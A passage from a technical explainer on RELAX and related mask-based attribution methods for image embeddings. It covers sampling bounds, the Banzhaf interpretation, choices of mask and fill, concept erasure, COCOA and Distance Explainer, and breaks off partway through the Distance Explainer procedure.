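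Each term of this sum has mean $-pt$, because $M(s - r)$ averages to zero. Replacing one mask changes the sum by at most $b - a$. (If $r + t$ is above $b$, the estimate can't get that high at all.) McDiarmid's inequality limits the probability that the sum rises from its mean of $-Npt$ to zero, and the same argument works for estimates that are too low. Together they give

$$P\left(|\hat r - r| \ge t\right) \le 2\exp\left(\frac{-2Np^2t^2}{(b-a)^2}\right)$$

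If we know only that similarities lie between 0 and 1, dividing at $p = 1/2$ takes four times as many masks for the same $t$, but this is no real loss because division also doubles the scores. Petsiuk and colleagues divide by the expected visibility, which is a fixed number, so the same result follows directly from Theorem 1. But only division by the actual visibility benefits from a narrow range of similarities. For the broken extractor in the earlier example, $b - a$ is zero, so the error under this division is also zero.

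With $\delta = 0.01$, the bounds compare as follows:

| Case | Error with 3,000 masks | Masks for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel, similarity from 0 to 1 | 0.030 | 26,492 |
| All 50,176 pixels, similarity from 0 to 1 | 0.052 | 80,609 |
| One pixel, similarity from −1 to 1 | 0.059 | 105,967 |
| One pixel, divided score, $p = 1/2$, similarity from 0 to 1 | 0.059 | 105,967 |

### The newer bound in REPEAT

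REPEAT makes ten RELAX maps for each image, which would take 30,000 masked copies at 3,000 masks per map. To reduce this number, Wickstrøm and colleagues derive a new bound in the appendix to the REPEAT preprint. They observe that similarities rarely get near 0 or 1, because a mask hides a lot of the image but never all of it. If $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest similarity, their theorem requires

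$$N \ge (b - a)\,\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

They embedded 1,000 masked copies of each of 1,000 PASCAL VOC images with a ResNet-18 and found $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.84$. They report that an error of 0.035 with probability 0.95 requires 1,258 masks, but they accept an error of 0.04, which requires only about 1,000. They argue that noisier maps differ more from one another, and that this diversity helps when combining several maps.

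With $b - a = 0.34$, the formula gives 512, not the reported 1,258. A factor of about 0.84 would give the reported figure. This is the value of $b$, so the calculation may have used 0 for $a$.

The formula itself also needs correcting. McDiarmid's inequality involves the square of the range, and their proof drops the square at the last step. More importantly, the proof treats $sM$ as if it lay between $a$ and $b$, although a hidden pixel has $sM = 0$. The range is therefore from 0 to $b$, and the correct condition for the sample mean is

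$$N \ge b^2\,\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

This gives 1,063 masks, so the reported 1,258 are enough, but the 512 from the printed formula would not be. For the divided score, $b - a$ is the right range. At $p = 1/2$ the bound from the previous subsection requires 697 masks.

Most of REPEAT's reduction in masks comes from accepting a larger error. Wickstrøm and colleagues describe an error of 0.035 with probability 0.95 as similar to the error in RELAX, but Theorem 1 gives an error of 0.025 for 3,000 masks at that probability. For an error of 0.035, the theorem requires only 1,506 masks, without measuring any similarities.

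Using measured values of $a$ and $b$ is also a problem because the highest similarity in a sample is not an upper limit. A mask that happened to show the whole image would give a similarity of 1. The values also come from a ResNet-18, while the main experiments in REPEAT use a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. In the ResNet-50 map with scores around 0.8, some copies probably had similarities above 0.84.

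Still, the measured range makes the original claim about RELAX more believable. When the similarity depends little on any one pixel, the normal approximation gives the divided score a standard deviation of about $1.2\,\sigma_s/\sqrt N$, where $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the similarity. If the similarity stays between 0.5 and 0.84, $\sigma_s$ is at most 0.17, and the 99% error with 3,000 masks is at most about 0.0096. The claimed error of 0.01 may therefore well be right for each pixel taken separately, in the maps that the code produces and for encoders like this one, although Theorem 1 doesn't prove it.

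### Theorem 2: an inner product with a mean

Theorem 2 applies when $s$ is a Mercer kernel, that is, a similarity function that equals an inner product once some function $\phi$ has transformed both vectors. It rewrites the score as

$$\bar R_{ij} = \left\langle \phi(h),\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \phi(\bar h_n)\,M_{ij}(n) \right\rangle$$

To prove this, we replace each $s(h, \bar h_n)$ in the sample mean with $\langle \phi(h), \phi(\bar h_n)\rangle$ and use linearity to move the sum inside the inner product.

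Cosine similarity meets the condition with a $\phi$ that divides each vector by its length, because the inner product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. This also works for vectors with negative entries. The zero vector has length 0 and can't be divided by it, but setting $\phi(0) = 0$ gives it the similarity of 0 used in the three-region example.

That example illustrates the theorem. Region A is visible in four of the eight masked copies. Divided by their lengths, the embeddings of two of these copies are (0.894, 0.447) and those of the other two are (1, 0). Adding the four and dividing by eight gives (0.474, 0.112). The original's embedding, divided by its length, is (0.894, 0.447). Its inner product with (0.474, 0.112) is 0.474, which is A's score in the earlier table.

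Euclidean distance fails the condition. The distance from a vector to itself is 0, so if Euclidean distance were a kernel, $\phi(h)$ would have length 0 for every $h$ and all similarities would be 0. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the experiment in which Wickstrøm and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with distance.

The RELAX paper points out that many established statistical methods also score a point by its inner product with a mean. A simple classifier, for instance, may compare a new point with the mean of each class. The paper concludes that RELAX has a foundation in well-known statistics. This is a fair description, but the theorem only writes the same number in another way and gives no reason to think that the number measures importance.

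The rewriting is useful in practice because the masked embeddings $\bar h_n$ don't depend on what we compare them with. A program that stores all 3,000 of them can replace $h$ with the embedding of another image and compute a new map without running the encoder on the masked copies again.

### Theorem 3: a density estimate

Theorem 3 describes the score as a Parzen estimate of probability density. This standard method places a small hill, called a window, on every data point and averages the hills, so the result is high where data points are crowded together. For the average to be a probability density, each window must be non-negative and integrate to one over the whole space.

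The data points here are the embeddings of the masked copies, and each counts in proportion to the pixel's visibility in its mask:

$$p_{ij}(h) = \frac{\sum_n s(h, \bar h_n)\,M_{ij}(n)}{\sum_n M_{ij}(n)}$$

This is the divided score. According to the theorem, the undivided score $\bar R_{ij}$ is proportional to it if $s$ is a valid Parzen window. A pixel would then score highly when the copies that show it have embeddings concentrated near the original's.

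The proof multiplies $\bar R_{ij}$ by $N/\sum_n M_{ij}(n)$ to get the formula above. This works for any function $s$, and the condition on $s$ is needed only to call the result a density. Cosine similarity doesn't meet that condition. It ignores vector length, so it stays constant along any ray from the origin. Its integral over the embedding space is therefore infinite and can't be rescaled to 1.

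One could repair the theorem by considering only directions and replacing negative similarities with 0. The window would then have the same finite integral wherever its centre is, and the scores wouldn't change for embeddings without negative numbers. But the window would cover half of all directions, and at 60 degrees from its centre it would still be half as high as at its peak. The density estimate would therefore be too smooth to show much about how the masked copies are distributed.

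### What the score converges to

As the number of masks grows, the estimate approaches $R_{ij}$, so it is worth asking what $R_{ij}$ means. The answer is simplest if the masks show or hide whole regions independently, each with probability $p$. The score is a background term plus the covariance of similarity and visibility. For a region that is either visible or hidden, the average similarity is

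$$\mathbb{E}[s] = p\,\mathbb{E}[s \mid M_i = 1] + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[s \mid M_i = 0]$$

Substituting this into $\text{Cov}(s, M_i) = p\,\mathbb{E}[s \mid M_i = 1] - p\,\mathbb{E}[s]$ gives

$$\text{Cov}(s, M_i) = p(1-p)\left(\mathbb{E}[s \mid M_i = 1] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid M_i = 0]\right)$$

Because the regions are independent, the other regions have the same distribution in both averages. The difference in brackets is therefore the average change in similarity when we reveal region $i$ and leave the rest of the mask unchanged.

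At $p = 1/2$, every combination of the other regions is equally likely. With $d$ regions, and $v(S)$ for the similarity when exactly the regions in the set $S$ are visible, the average change is

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

This is the Banzhaf value, which game theorists use to measure a player's influence in a coalition. As Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain, it gives every coalition equal weight, while the better-known Shapley value averages over the orders in which players could join. Since $p(1-p) = 1/4$, the RELAX score is

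$$R_i = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[s] + \tfrac14\,\beta_i$$

In the three-region example, revealing A raises the similarity from 0 to 0.894 if B is hidden, and from 0.447 to 1 if B is visible. The average of the two changes is 0.724, and a quarter of that is 0.181, the covariance found earlier. The difference Hatakeyama and colleagues proposed to replace the RISE score thus equals the Banzhaf value when the regions are independent and $p = 1/2$.

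The result extends to the actual masks, which have soft edges. For a given grid position, a pixel's mask value is a weighted average of nearby cells, so its covariance with the similarity is the same weighted average of the cells' covariances. Once we remove the background, a RELAX map at $p = 1/2$ is a quarter of the cells' Banzhaf values, blurred by the interpolation and averaged over the possible grid positions.

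Other methods, such as the linear regression in *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024), estimate the same values more directly. Regression works because, when regions are masked independently, the best-fitting coefficient for a region is its covariance divided by $p(1-p)$, which is the average change. The paper's experiments compare estimates with exact values on eight datasets, mostly for decision trees, where exact calculation is fast even with many inputs. For an image encoder and a 7 by 7 grid, the exact values would require $2^{49}$, or about 560 trillion, masked copies for each grid position.

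The Banzhaf value makes it easier to see how the choice of masks affects the result. The choice does not affect the ranking of regions if the model is linear, because revealing a region then changes the output by the same amount whatever else is visible. In line with this, *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) derives that the RISE score of a linear model is the gradient times the input, up to a constant factor and an added constant. The similarity between two embeddings is rarely a linear function of the mask, so the choice can usually matter.

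Suppose a photograph shows ten birds, each in its own region, and the similarity is 1 if at least one bird is visible and 0 if none is. Revealing a bird changes the similarity only when the other nine are hidden, so the average change is $(1-p)^9$. At $p = 1/2$ this is 0.002, so the map is nearly zero on the birds, even though hiding all ten would reduce the similarity to zero. At $p = 0.1$ the average change is 0.387.

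Theorem 1 applies to both settings. More masks bring each estimate closer to its limit, 0.002 or 0.387, but using more masks doesn't help us decide which limit better describes how much the encoder depends on a bird. Sarpong and Commey point out that every attribution method makes assumptions, and for RISE they identify the distribution of the masks as the choice that users need to report. The theorems guarantee convergence to an average over whatever masks the user has chosen, and they would also hold if the hidden regions were grey or blurred instead of black.

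## Choosing what to hide and what to put in its place

Even with plenty of masks, RELAX can produce different maps for the same encoder and image if one run hides small patches with black and another hides large patches with blur. The standard settings are a 7 by 7 grid with soft edges, half of the image visible, and black as the fill. Each of these settings can change which regions score highly, and you can often see from the masked copies when a setting suits an image badly.

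### Redundancy and the share left visible

An encoder can often get the same information from more than one part of an image. Suppose regions A and C of a photograph show two similar birds, and region B shows the branch they sit on. As before, each letter is 1 if its region is visible and 0 if it is hidden. If the encoder returns the embedding (max(A, C), B), the original photograph's embedding is (1, 1).

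If we hide one region at a time, hiding either bird, A or C, changes nothing because the other is still visible, so both score zero. Hiding the branch, B, changes the embedding to (1, 0) and lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.707, so the branch scores 0.293. From this map, the extractor seems to use only the branch, but hiding both birds together also lowers the similarity by 0.293.

Random masks avoid this mistake because they sometimes hide both birds. When each region is visible half the time, the mean similarity is 0.729. The mean rises to 0.854 when A is visible, and A's score is the difference, 0.125. C also scores 0.125 and B scores 0.198, so each bird still scores less than the branch.

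As with the ten birds earlier, this gap depends on the share of the image that the masks leave visible. The table gives the average rise in similarity when we reveal a region. When the share is 0.5, this rise is twice the difference between the score and the mean.

| Share visible | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.297 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.396 |
| 0.1 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.628 |
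| Average over all shares | 0.285 | 0.285 | 0.431 |

At 0.9 the masks rarely hide both birds, so the birds almost vanish from the map again. At 0.1 the birds score nearly as high as the branch. The last row is the Shapley value, which can be computed by averaging over all shares from 0 to 1, as Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) explain in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*. Apart from rounding, its three values add up to 1, the full difference between the original and a blank copy. Scores at a high share measure what the image would lose without a region, while scores at a low share measure what the region can contribute almost alone.

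When coin tosses decide which of many regions to show, the share shown is rarely far from the chosen share. On a 7 by 7 grid with a chosen share of half, about 95% of masks show between 18 and 31 of the 49 cells. Rashid and colleagues studied the consequences in LIME, which also hides random regions and then fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. They took a photograph that a ResNet-50 classifier labels "hyena" with 99.46% probability and divided it into 50, 100, 150 or 200 superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. With 50 superpixels, the probabilities of the masked copies varied enough for LIME to identify the important regions. With more superpixels, the probabilities were closer together, and the importance scores became smaller and more alike.

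Rashid and colleagues divide the gap between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the copies' scores by the original's score, and treat a small result as a warning sign. The same check works for similarities. If 3,000 copies all have nearly the same similarity to the original, the map may be mostly sampling noise. Their remedy is to draw the number of visible regions uniformly from none to all, then weight the copies to correct for oversampling rare masks. The weighted copies still estimate the same average as before, so the remedy can reduce noise but doesn't change how redundant regions score.

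### The size and edges of the hidden patches

A finer grid can produce a more detailed map, but it also makes redundancy worse. Suppose an object covers exactly four cells of the 7 by 7 grid. A mask hides all four with probability 1/16, so about 188 of 3,000 masks remove the object completely. On a 14 by 14 grid, the same object covers 16 cells and the probability is 1 in 65,536, so probably none of the 3,000 masks would hide the whole object.

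Wickstrøm and colleagues tried the extreme case, independent pixel noise, and found that the resulting map did not explain the embedding. This is to be expected, since about half the pixels of every object stay visible.

Wickstrøm and colleagues also tried dropping square blocks. The map changed with the block size, and they argue that users would have to tune the size to the objects in each image. They show this on only one photograph and report no scores, and their own 7 by 7 grid also fixes a size in advance. The grid is probably less sensitive to size because neighbouring hidden cells join into larger patches of many shapes. A user can check this by computing the map with two grid sizes. If a region stands out with only one of them, its importance depends on the grid size.

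Soft mask edges leave a dim fringe in which part of an object may still be recognisable. Hard edges remove the fringe but can add information of their own. A black patch that follows the outline of a bird is still shaped like a bird. (Mask edges matter even more for HOG, which measures edges directly.)

### Superpixels on documents

Superpixels suit photographs because their borders tend to follow the borders of objects, so a single patch may cover a head or a wheel. On a scanned page, they cut through words and merge small text with the paper around it. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for LIME. They trained a ResNet-50 classifier on 320,000 scanned documents from the RVL-CDIP dataset and explained its decisions on invoices, budgets and forms. They filled hidden regions with black and compared two superpixel algorithms,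 Quickshift and SLIC, with regular grids and with boxes that text-recognition software drew around the text.

Agreement is the correlation between the region rankings from repeated runs. The insertion score is high if the classifier soon recognises a hidden page as its regions are revealed, highest-ranked first.

| Regions | Agreement between runs | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.080 |
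| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.374 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.764 |
| Text boxes and one region for the rest of the page | 0.875 | 0.179 |
| Text boxes and a 30 by 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.266 |

The agreement figures partly reflect the number of regions, because sixteen importance scores are easier to estimate than several hundred. Agreement also fell steadily as Telnoff and colleagues made the grid around the text boxes finer. A map with few regions can be stable but too coarse to be useful.

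The fall from 0.764 to 0.179 is harder to explain by the shape of the regions, since the text boxes are the same in both rows. Masks that use only text boxes presumably leave the paper unchanged. With the extra region, masks can also turn the paper black, and the classifier's training data probably contained few black pages with white boxes. If so, much of the advantage of text boxes comes from never hiding the background.

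The strongest argument for text boxes comes from identification codes. Many documents in RVL-CDIP carry codes specific to their class, and earlier work had shown that classifiers use them as a shortcut. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 images, and the text-box explanation ranked the code first in 15 of them. SLIC ranked the code among the top five regions in only five of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. Selecting the 15 images by their text-box ranking favoured text boxes, but the size of the gap still suggests that superpixels can conceal a shortcut. RELAX's grid may also blur a shortcut, because every mask that hides a code much smaller than a 32-pixel cell also hides its surroundings, so the map spreads the code's importance over them.

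### Black against noise

For RELAX itself, Wickstrøm and colleagues compared black with random noise as the fill. They drew the noise for each hidden pixel from a normal distribution with that pixel's mean and standard deviation across the dataset. These are the pointing-game scores on 1,000 PASCAL VOC images, averaged over three runs:

| Encoder | Black | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained with labels | 72.6% | 72.0% |
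| SimCLR | 68.7% | 66.6% |
| SwAV | 67.8% | 67.7% |

The higher scores quoted earlier for cosine similarity came from a separate sample of 100 images. Only SimCLR shows a clear difference between black and noise. On a second dataset, MS COCO, noise did slightly better with SwAV, at 85.1% against 84.7%. Across both datasets and three localisation scores, black did better in 12 of 18 comparisons, and five of the six in which noise did better were with SwAV. Wickstrøm and colleagues conclude that black performs best overall and say that the shift in pixel values from hiding regions did not affect their explanations.

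We can't use these scores to determine which fill gives the more faithful map. The pointing game counts a map as correct if its highest pixel lies on a labelled object, whether or not the encoder uses that object. If an encoder relies on the water around a boat, a faithful map should peak on the water, but the pointing game would count it as a miss. A fill that moved every map's peak onto a labelled object would score best, even if the maps were unfaithful.

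The comparison also doesn't test black against a natural-looking fill. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. The noise has the right average and spread at every pixel, but its pixels are independent of each other, so the hidden areas look like television static.

### When the copy looks strange

A masked copy lacks some of the original's information, but it also contains a patch of something else, and the patch itself may move the embedding. Suppose the embedding of the earlier cat photograph has a third number that responds to large dark shapes, so that the original is (3, 4, 0). Covering part of the wall with black might give (3, 4, 2), which has a similarity of 0.93 to the original. The method then assigns the wall some importance, even though the first two numbers, which describe the picture, are unchanged.

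A fill that resembles what it covers causes the opposite error, a score that is too low. Black barely changes a black cat, so the masked copy's embedding stays similar to the original's and the cat scores low. Rashid and colleagues show a related case with a photograph of an indigo bunting, a blue bird, divided into 84 superpixels. When they filled the masked superpixels with black, the classifier's probabilities for the copies covered the whole range. When they used each superpixel's average colour, which is LIME's default, most probabilities stayed near the top of the range, presumably because the coloured patches still looked enough like the bird.

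Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, measured how unusual the embeddings of such copies are in six encoders. Unlike the LIME studies, they studied embeddings directly. They made collages of four small pictures, covered one picture in each, and measured the distance from the copy's embedding to the nearest embedding of an unaltered collage. A larger distance means a more unusual embedding.

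| Fill | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | ResNet-50 | SigLIP | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.39 | 1.50 | 1.32 | 1.43 | 1.12 | 1.48 |
| Grey | 1.39 | 1.48 | 1.27 | 1.43 | 1.08 | 1.22 |
| White | 1.35 | 1.43 | 1.31 | 1.43 | 1.10 | 1.45 |
| Average colour | 1.35 | 1.45 | 1.26 | 1.39 | 1.09 | 1.29 |
| Heavy blur | 1.06 | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.56 | 1.26 | 1.52 |
| Random pixels | 1.71 | 1.89 | 2.08 | 2.55 | 1.10 | 1.22 |

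No fill is best for every encoder. Blur gives the least unusual embeddings for DINOv2 and DINOv3 but the most unusual for ConvNeXt and ViT. This makes it harder to compare two encoders, because the same fill may disturb one more than the other, and their maps would then differ for that reason alone.

Random pixels are the worst fill for four of the six encoders, and for ResNet-50 they are much worse than black. In the RELAX comparison, pointing game scores differed little between black and noise for two of the three ResNet-50 encoders. The noise there was probably milder, but the difference between the two results is consistent with the suspicion that a localisation score can miss the disturbance caused by a noisy fill.

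A user can run the same check without labels by embedding some ordinary images and some masked copies and comparing the distances. A low score isn't enough to recommend a fill, though. An unchanged copy would also score very low, and a weak blur might too, because it leaves the object visible.

### Photorealistic fills

A generative model can replace the hidden region with something that could have been in the photograph. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) did this with LIME, using LaMa, a network that fills gaps in images. They tested a classifier, InceptionV3, so their results don't directly concern embeddings. In their motivating example, a photograph of a band-aid, the band-aid ranked first in the map made with LaMa, but not in any map made with the eight fixed fills they tried, which included black and several average colours.

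One test of realism compared InceptionV3's internal activations for 10,000 real images with those for 50,000 masked copies. The Fréchet distance between the two sets, which is low if their means and spreads are similar, was 6.7 when the masked areas were filled with LaMa, 30.5 with average colours and 56.5 with DeepFill, an older generative model. By this measure, a generated fill can be less realistic than a plain colour.

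The gain in the maps was much smaller. Lindl and colleagues cropped each of 100 photographs to the regions the map marked as important, and scored the crop as better if it was small and the classifier still recognised it. The mean score was −1.82 for the best LaMa setting and −1.63 for average colours, where lower is better. The scores for the middle half of the images spanned more than 1 point with either method, so a difference of 0.19 is modest. Repeated runs also agreed with each other slightly less when using LaMa (0.852 against 0.889, where 1 is complete agreement), and each explanation took about 12 seconds instead of 4.4.

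A good generator may also redraw the hidden object. In one photograph, a mask covered three rose hips but left thin strips visible at their edges, and LaMa rebuilt the rose hips from the strips. When Lindl and colleagues enlarged the mask by 8 pixels on every side, LaMa painted background instead and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply. Across the 100 images, however, enlarging the masks by 3 pixels gave the best mean score, and enlarging them by 8 gave a worse score than leaving them unchanged.

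The same problem could be serious for RELAX. Its masks have soft edges, which would leave some of the hidden content faintly visible and help the generator restore it, so the masks would need hard edges. Random grids also tend to leave part of an object visible, and a generator could fill in the rest. The copy's embedding would then stay close to the original's, and the object would score low even if the encoder depends on it.

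Even a perfect generator changes what the score measures. It can fill in the middle of a lawn from the edges, so hiding the middle has almost no effect on the embedding, whether or not the encoder uses that region. The map then highlights regions that the encoder uses and that the generator cannot predict from their surroundings. That may be what a user wants to know, but the map depends on the generator as well as the encoder.

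### Removing a concept from the embedding

Context can also preserve information in the embedding when no generator is involved. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve a classifier's prediction when all other concepts in a fixed vocabulary are erased from its embedding. For some photographs of ships, keeping "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the prediction "ship". They worked with classifiers and did not hide pixels, but the result suggests a problem for masks. If an encoder associates harbours with ships, a copy that shows only the harbour may have an embedding much like the original's, in which case the ship's pixels would get a low score.

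Changing the embedding instead of the image avoids strange pixels altogether. Roberts and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary of directions and writes each embedding as a sum of a few of them:

$$a \approx \sum_i u_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is a direction treated as a concept, such as "stripes", and $u_i$ is its strength in this image. The method removes concept $k$ by subtracting $u_k v_k$ from the embedding, then measures how much the result's similarity to another image's embedding has changed.

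On the collages, this produced embeddings that were less unusual than those from any pixel fill, for all six encoders. With DINOv3, for example, the score was 0.84, against 1.28 for the best fill. On photographs of clothes, the advantage appeared only when the dictionary had about 200 concepts or more, because each direction in a small dictionary combines many properties.

Roberts and colleagues also tested whether a linear regression could recover the cosine similarity of two images from the concept importances. With 1,500 concepts, the regression explained 94% of the variance on new pairs, compared with 73% for importances computed by blurring. With 2,000 concepts, it did far worse than guessing the mean, while the blurring version still explained 66%. They fitted the regression to only 2,400 pairs, which is very few for 2,000 coefficients, so the poor result probably reflects overfitting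 more than a defect in the concepts. The test therefore provides little evidence about dictionaries of that size.

Concepts can overlap, just as regions can be redundant. In one pair of collages, the first contained a truck and the second contained a car but no truck. Removing the truck lowered the collages' similarity, which Roberts and colleagues attribute to wheels, windows and other parts that trucks and cars share.

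Erasing one concept from an embedding can change the strength of others. Suppose an embedding is (3, 4), and two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their strengths, measured by the dot product, are 3 and 5. Subtracting the first concept leaves (0, 4) and lowers the strength of the second to 3.2. Canizales and colleagues propose an erasure method that keeps the strengths of the other concepts fixed. Here it moves the embedding to (0, 6.25), which is further from the original than (0, 4) is.

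An altered embedding can be as artificial as an altered photograph. Another method in their study, for example, rebuilds the embedding from a few concepts before erasing any, so the embedding can change even when the user erases nothing. With VGG19, a classifier network, rebuilding alone often changed the prediction, and they dropped the method for that network.

Removing a concept also measures something different from RELAX. It changes the embedding after the encoder has processed the image, so it shows how a similarity depends on the embedding's contents without showing which pixels produced them. Roberts and colleagues add heatmaps of where each concept is active, but measuring how a region affects the embedding still requires changing that region and running the encoder again.

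### Inputs with several views

Some systems embed several images, or views, of the same thing together, and RELAX then needs a mask for each view. Wickstrøm and colleagues tried this with Completer, a clustering method that encodes each of two views with a separate encoder and joins the embeddings end to end. It then groups the joint embeddings with K-means, which assigns each item to the nearest cluster centre. They drew independent masks for the two views, embedded the masked pair, and compared its joint embedding with that of the unmasked pair. The resulting similarity counts towards the importance of the visible pixels in both views.

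Independent masks matter because a shared mask would hide the same place in both views at once. Corresponding pixels would then get identical scores even if the system used only one view. In the published example, one view is a handwritten digit and the other is a noisier version of it. The maps suggest that Completer uses both views, but this is a single example, and the two maps can be compared only if they use the same colour scale.

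The lengths of the two embeddings also affect the comparison. If the first view contributes 10 to the joint embedding and the second contributes 1, the joint embedding is (10, 1). Hiding the second view gives (10, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.995 to the original, while hiding the first gives (0, 1), with a similarity of 0.10. The second view would seem almost irrelevant, which is reasonable if K-means receives the same unscaled numbers. But K-means uses distances, so a region that changes only the length of the joint embedding could move the image into another cluster without appearing in either map.

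## Explaining similarity to other images, and methods that need fewer masks

RELAX compares every masked copy with the unmasked original, so it can show only which regions keep an image's embedding close to that of the original. Someone debugging an image search usually has a different question, such as why a query returned one photograph but not a similar one.

Two later methods address such questions. *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced COCOA, which finds the regions that make an image similar to one set of images, the corpus, but not to another, the foil. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (Meijer and Bos, 2025) describes a method that looks for the regions that move the embeddings of two items closer together or further apart. One of the items can be a caption.

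Both methods still embed a thousand or more masked copies. Two others, like RELAX, show which parts of an image affect its embedding, but they need far fewer passes through the encoder. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) turns the embedding into a single number that gradient methods can explain. *Finding NEM-U* (Møller, Igel and colleagues, 2024) trains a second network to produce the map directly.

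### A corpus and a foil

COCOA gives each masked copy $x$ a score equal to its average similarity to the corpus $C$ minus its average similarity to $m$ foil images $v_1, \dots, v_m$:

$$\gamma(x) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} s(f(x), f(c)) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} s(f(x), f(v_k))$$

This score replaces the class probability in RISE or any other method that explains a single output. With RISE masks, the procedure differs from RELAX only in the score.

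The choice of foil can reverse the ranking of the regions. Suppose a photograph shows a dog's head, A, on a lawn, B, and the encoder returns the embedding (A, B). The corpus contains only dogs on lawns, all with the embedding (0.8, 0.6). The foil could be cats on lawns, with the embedding (0, 1), or dogs indoors, with the embedding (1, 0). The table gives the average change in the score when we reveal a region, with each region visible half the time.

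| Each copy's score | Head | Lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the original (RELAX) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Similarity to dogs on lawns | 0.595 | 0.395 |
| The same, minus similarity to cats on lawns | 0.741 | −0.459 |
| The same, minus similarity to dogs indoors | −0.259 | 0.541 |

The unmasked photograph has a score of 0.283 with either foil, but the explanations are opposite. The head makes the picture look like dogs on lawns rather than cats on lawns, and the lawn makes it look like dogs on lawns rather than dogs indoors. The lawn scores −0.459 because revealing it moves the copy towards the cats, so a negative value here doesn't mean that the encoder ignores the region.

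Lin and colleagues prove that the score can be written as one dot product. If $u(x)$ is the embedding of $x$ divided by its length, then

$$\gamma(x) = u(x) \cdot \left(\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} u(c) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} u(v_k)\right)$$

The bracket is a direction that points towards the corpus and away from the foil. Anything the two sets have in common on average cancels out. This matters because part of an embedding may be nearly the same for all photographs, and a region can score highly in RELAX merely by making a copy look like a photograph. As with RELAX, a program can reuse the stored embeddings of the masked copies to try another corpus or foil.

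The foil is usually a random sample of images, so its average similarity is an estimate. Lin and colleagues derive a bound that, for an error below 0.05 with probability 0.99, requires 1,060 foil images if embeddings contain no negative numbers and 4,239 if they do. They used 1,500 with ResNets, which is enough. In practice, anything from 100 to 5,000 foil images gave similar results. A corpus of one image worked fairly well, and results barely changed above 20 images.

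### What the corpus and the foil each contribute

Lin and colleagues tested COCOA with SimCLR on ImageNet, SimSiam (another self-supervised method) on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and a classifier of normal and abnormal X-rays. Each corpus contained 100 images of one class. They revealed the regions of a blurred image in order of importance and recorded how strongly a classifier on top of the embedding predicted the corpus class. The table shows the insertion scores for maps from 5,000 RISE masks, where higher is better. The explained image belongs to the corpus class in the first two columns and to another class in the last two.

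| Score used for the map | ImageNet, same class | X-rays, same class | CIFAR-10, other class | X-rays, other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the original (RELAX) | 0.396 | 0.704 | 0.039 | 0.330 |
| Similarity to the original, minus foil | 0.424 | 0.730 | 0.040 | 0.307 |
| Similarity to the corpus | 0.394 | 0.701 | 0.086 | 0.497 |
| COCOA | 0.456 | 0.840 | 0.107 | 0.590 |
| Random order | 0.269 | 0.624 | 0.070 | 0.406 |

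When the image belongs to the corpus class, using the corpus alone does no better than RELAX, and most of the gain comes from adding the foil. When the image belongs to another class, the corpus matters most. RELAX then does worse than a random order, as expected, because it ranks the regions typical of the image's own class first.

COCOA scored better in nearly all of these comparisons. One exception was on CIFAR-10 with Integrated Gradients, a gradient method, where similarity to the original had an insertion score of 0.403 and COCOA had 0.386. But the test's design favours COCOA, because it measures movement towards one class and away from the others, which is close to what COCOA explains when given a corpus of that class and a random foil. So although the results show that COCOA works well for its own purpose, they don't show that RELAX is bad at explaining similarity to the original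 image.

COCOA can also use captions in place of images. CLIP is a pair of encoders that place photographs and captions in the same embedding space, so the corpus can be the single caption "This is a photo of a zebra" and the foil can be captions for other objects. With 20,000 masks per map, Lin and colleagues could pick out either the bicycle or the car in a photograph that shows both. They also separated a bee from a flower in another picture, and located the zebras using either "zebra" or "stripes". They give only example maps for this experiment, without scores.

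Those maps stretch the colours from the lowest to the highest value in each picture, so a caption that names something absent from the photograph would still turn some region red. Lin and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that COCOA can't explain similarity to a corpus the encoder has learned nothing about. A careful user would check the unmasked image's score before looking at the map.

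In the other application, the corpus is the original photograph and the explained image is a flipped, cropped, recoloured or rotated version of it. For a photograph of an English springer, the map highlighted the dog's face in every version that SimCLR's classifier labelled correctly. The rotated version, which the classifier labelled a llama, had its highest scores on the body. This suggests that the classifier relies on the face to label the altered images correctly, though the published evidence is a handful of pictures.

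### Distance Explainer

Distance Explainer compares an image with one reference item, which may be another image or a caption. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. The procedure is:

1. Embed the reference.
2. Make random masks as in RISE, and embed each masked copy of the image to be explained.
3. Compute the cosine distance from each copy to the reference and rank the masks by it.
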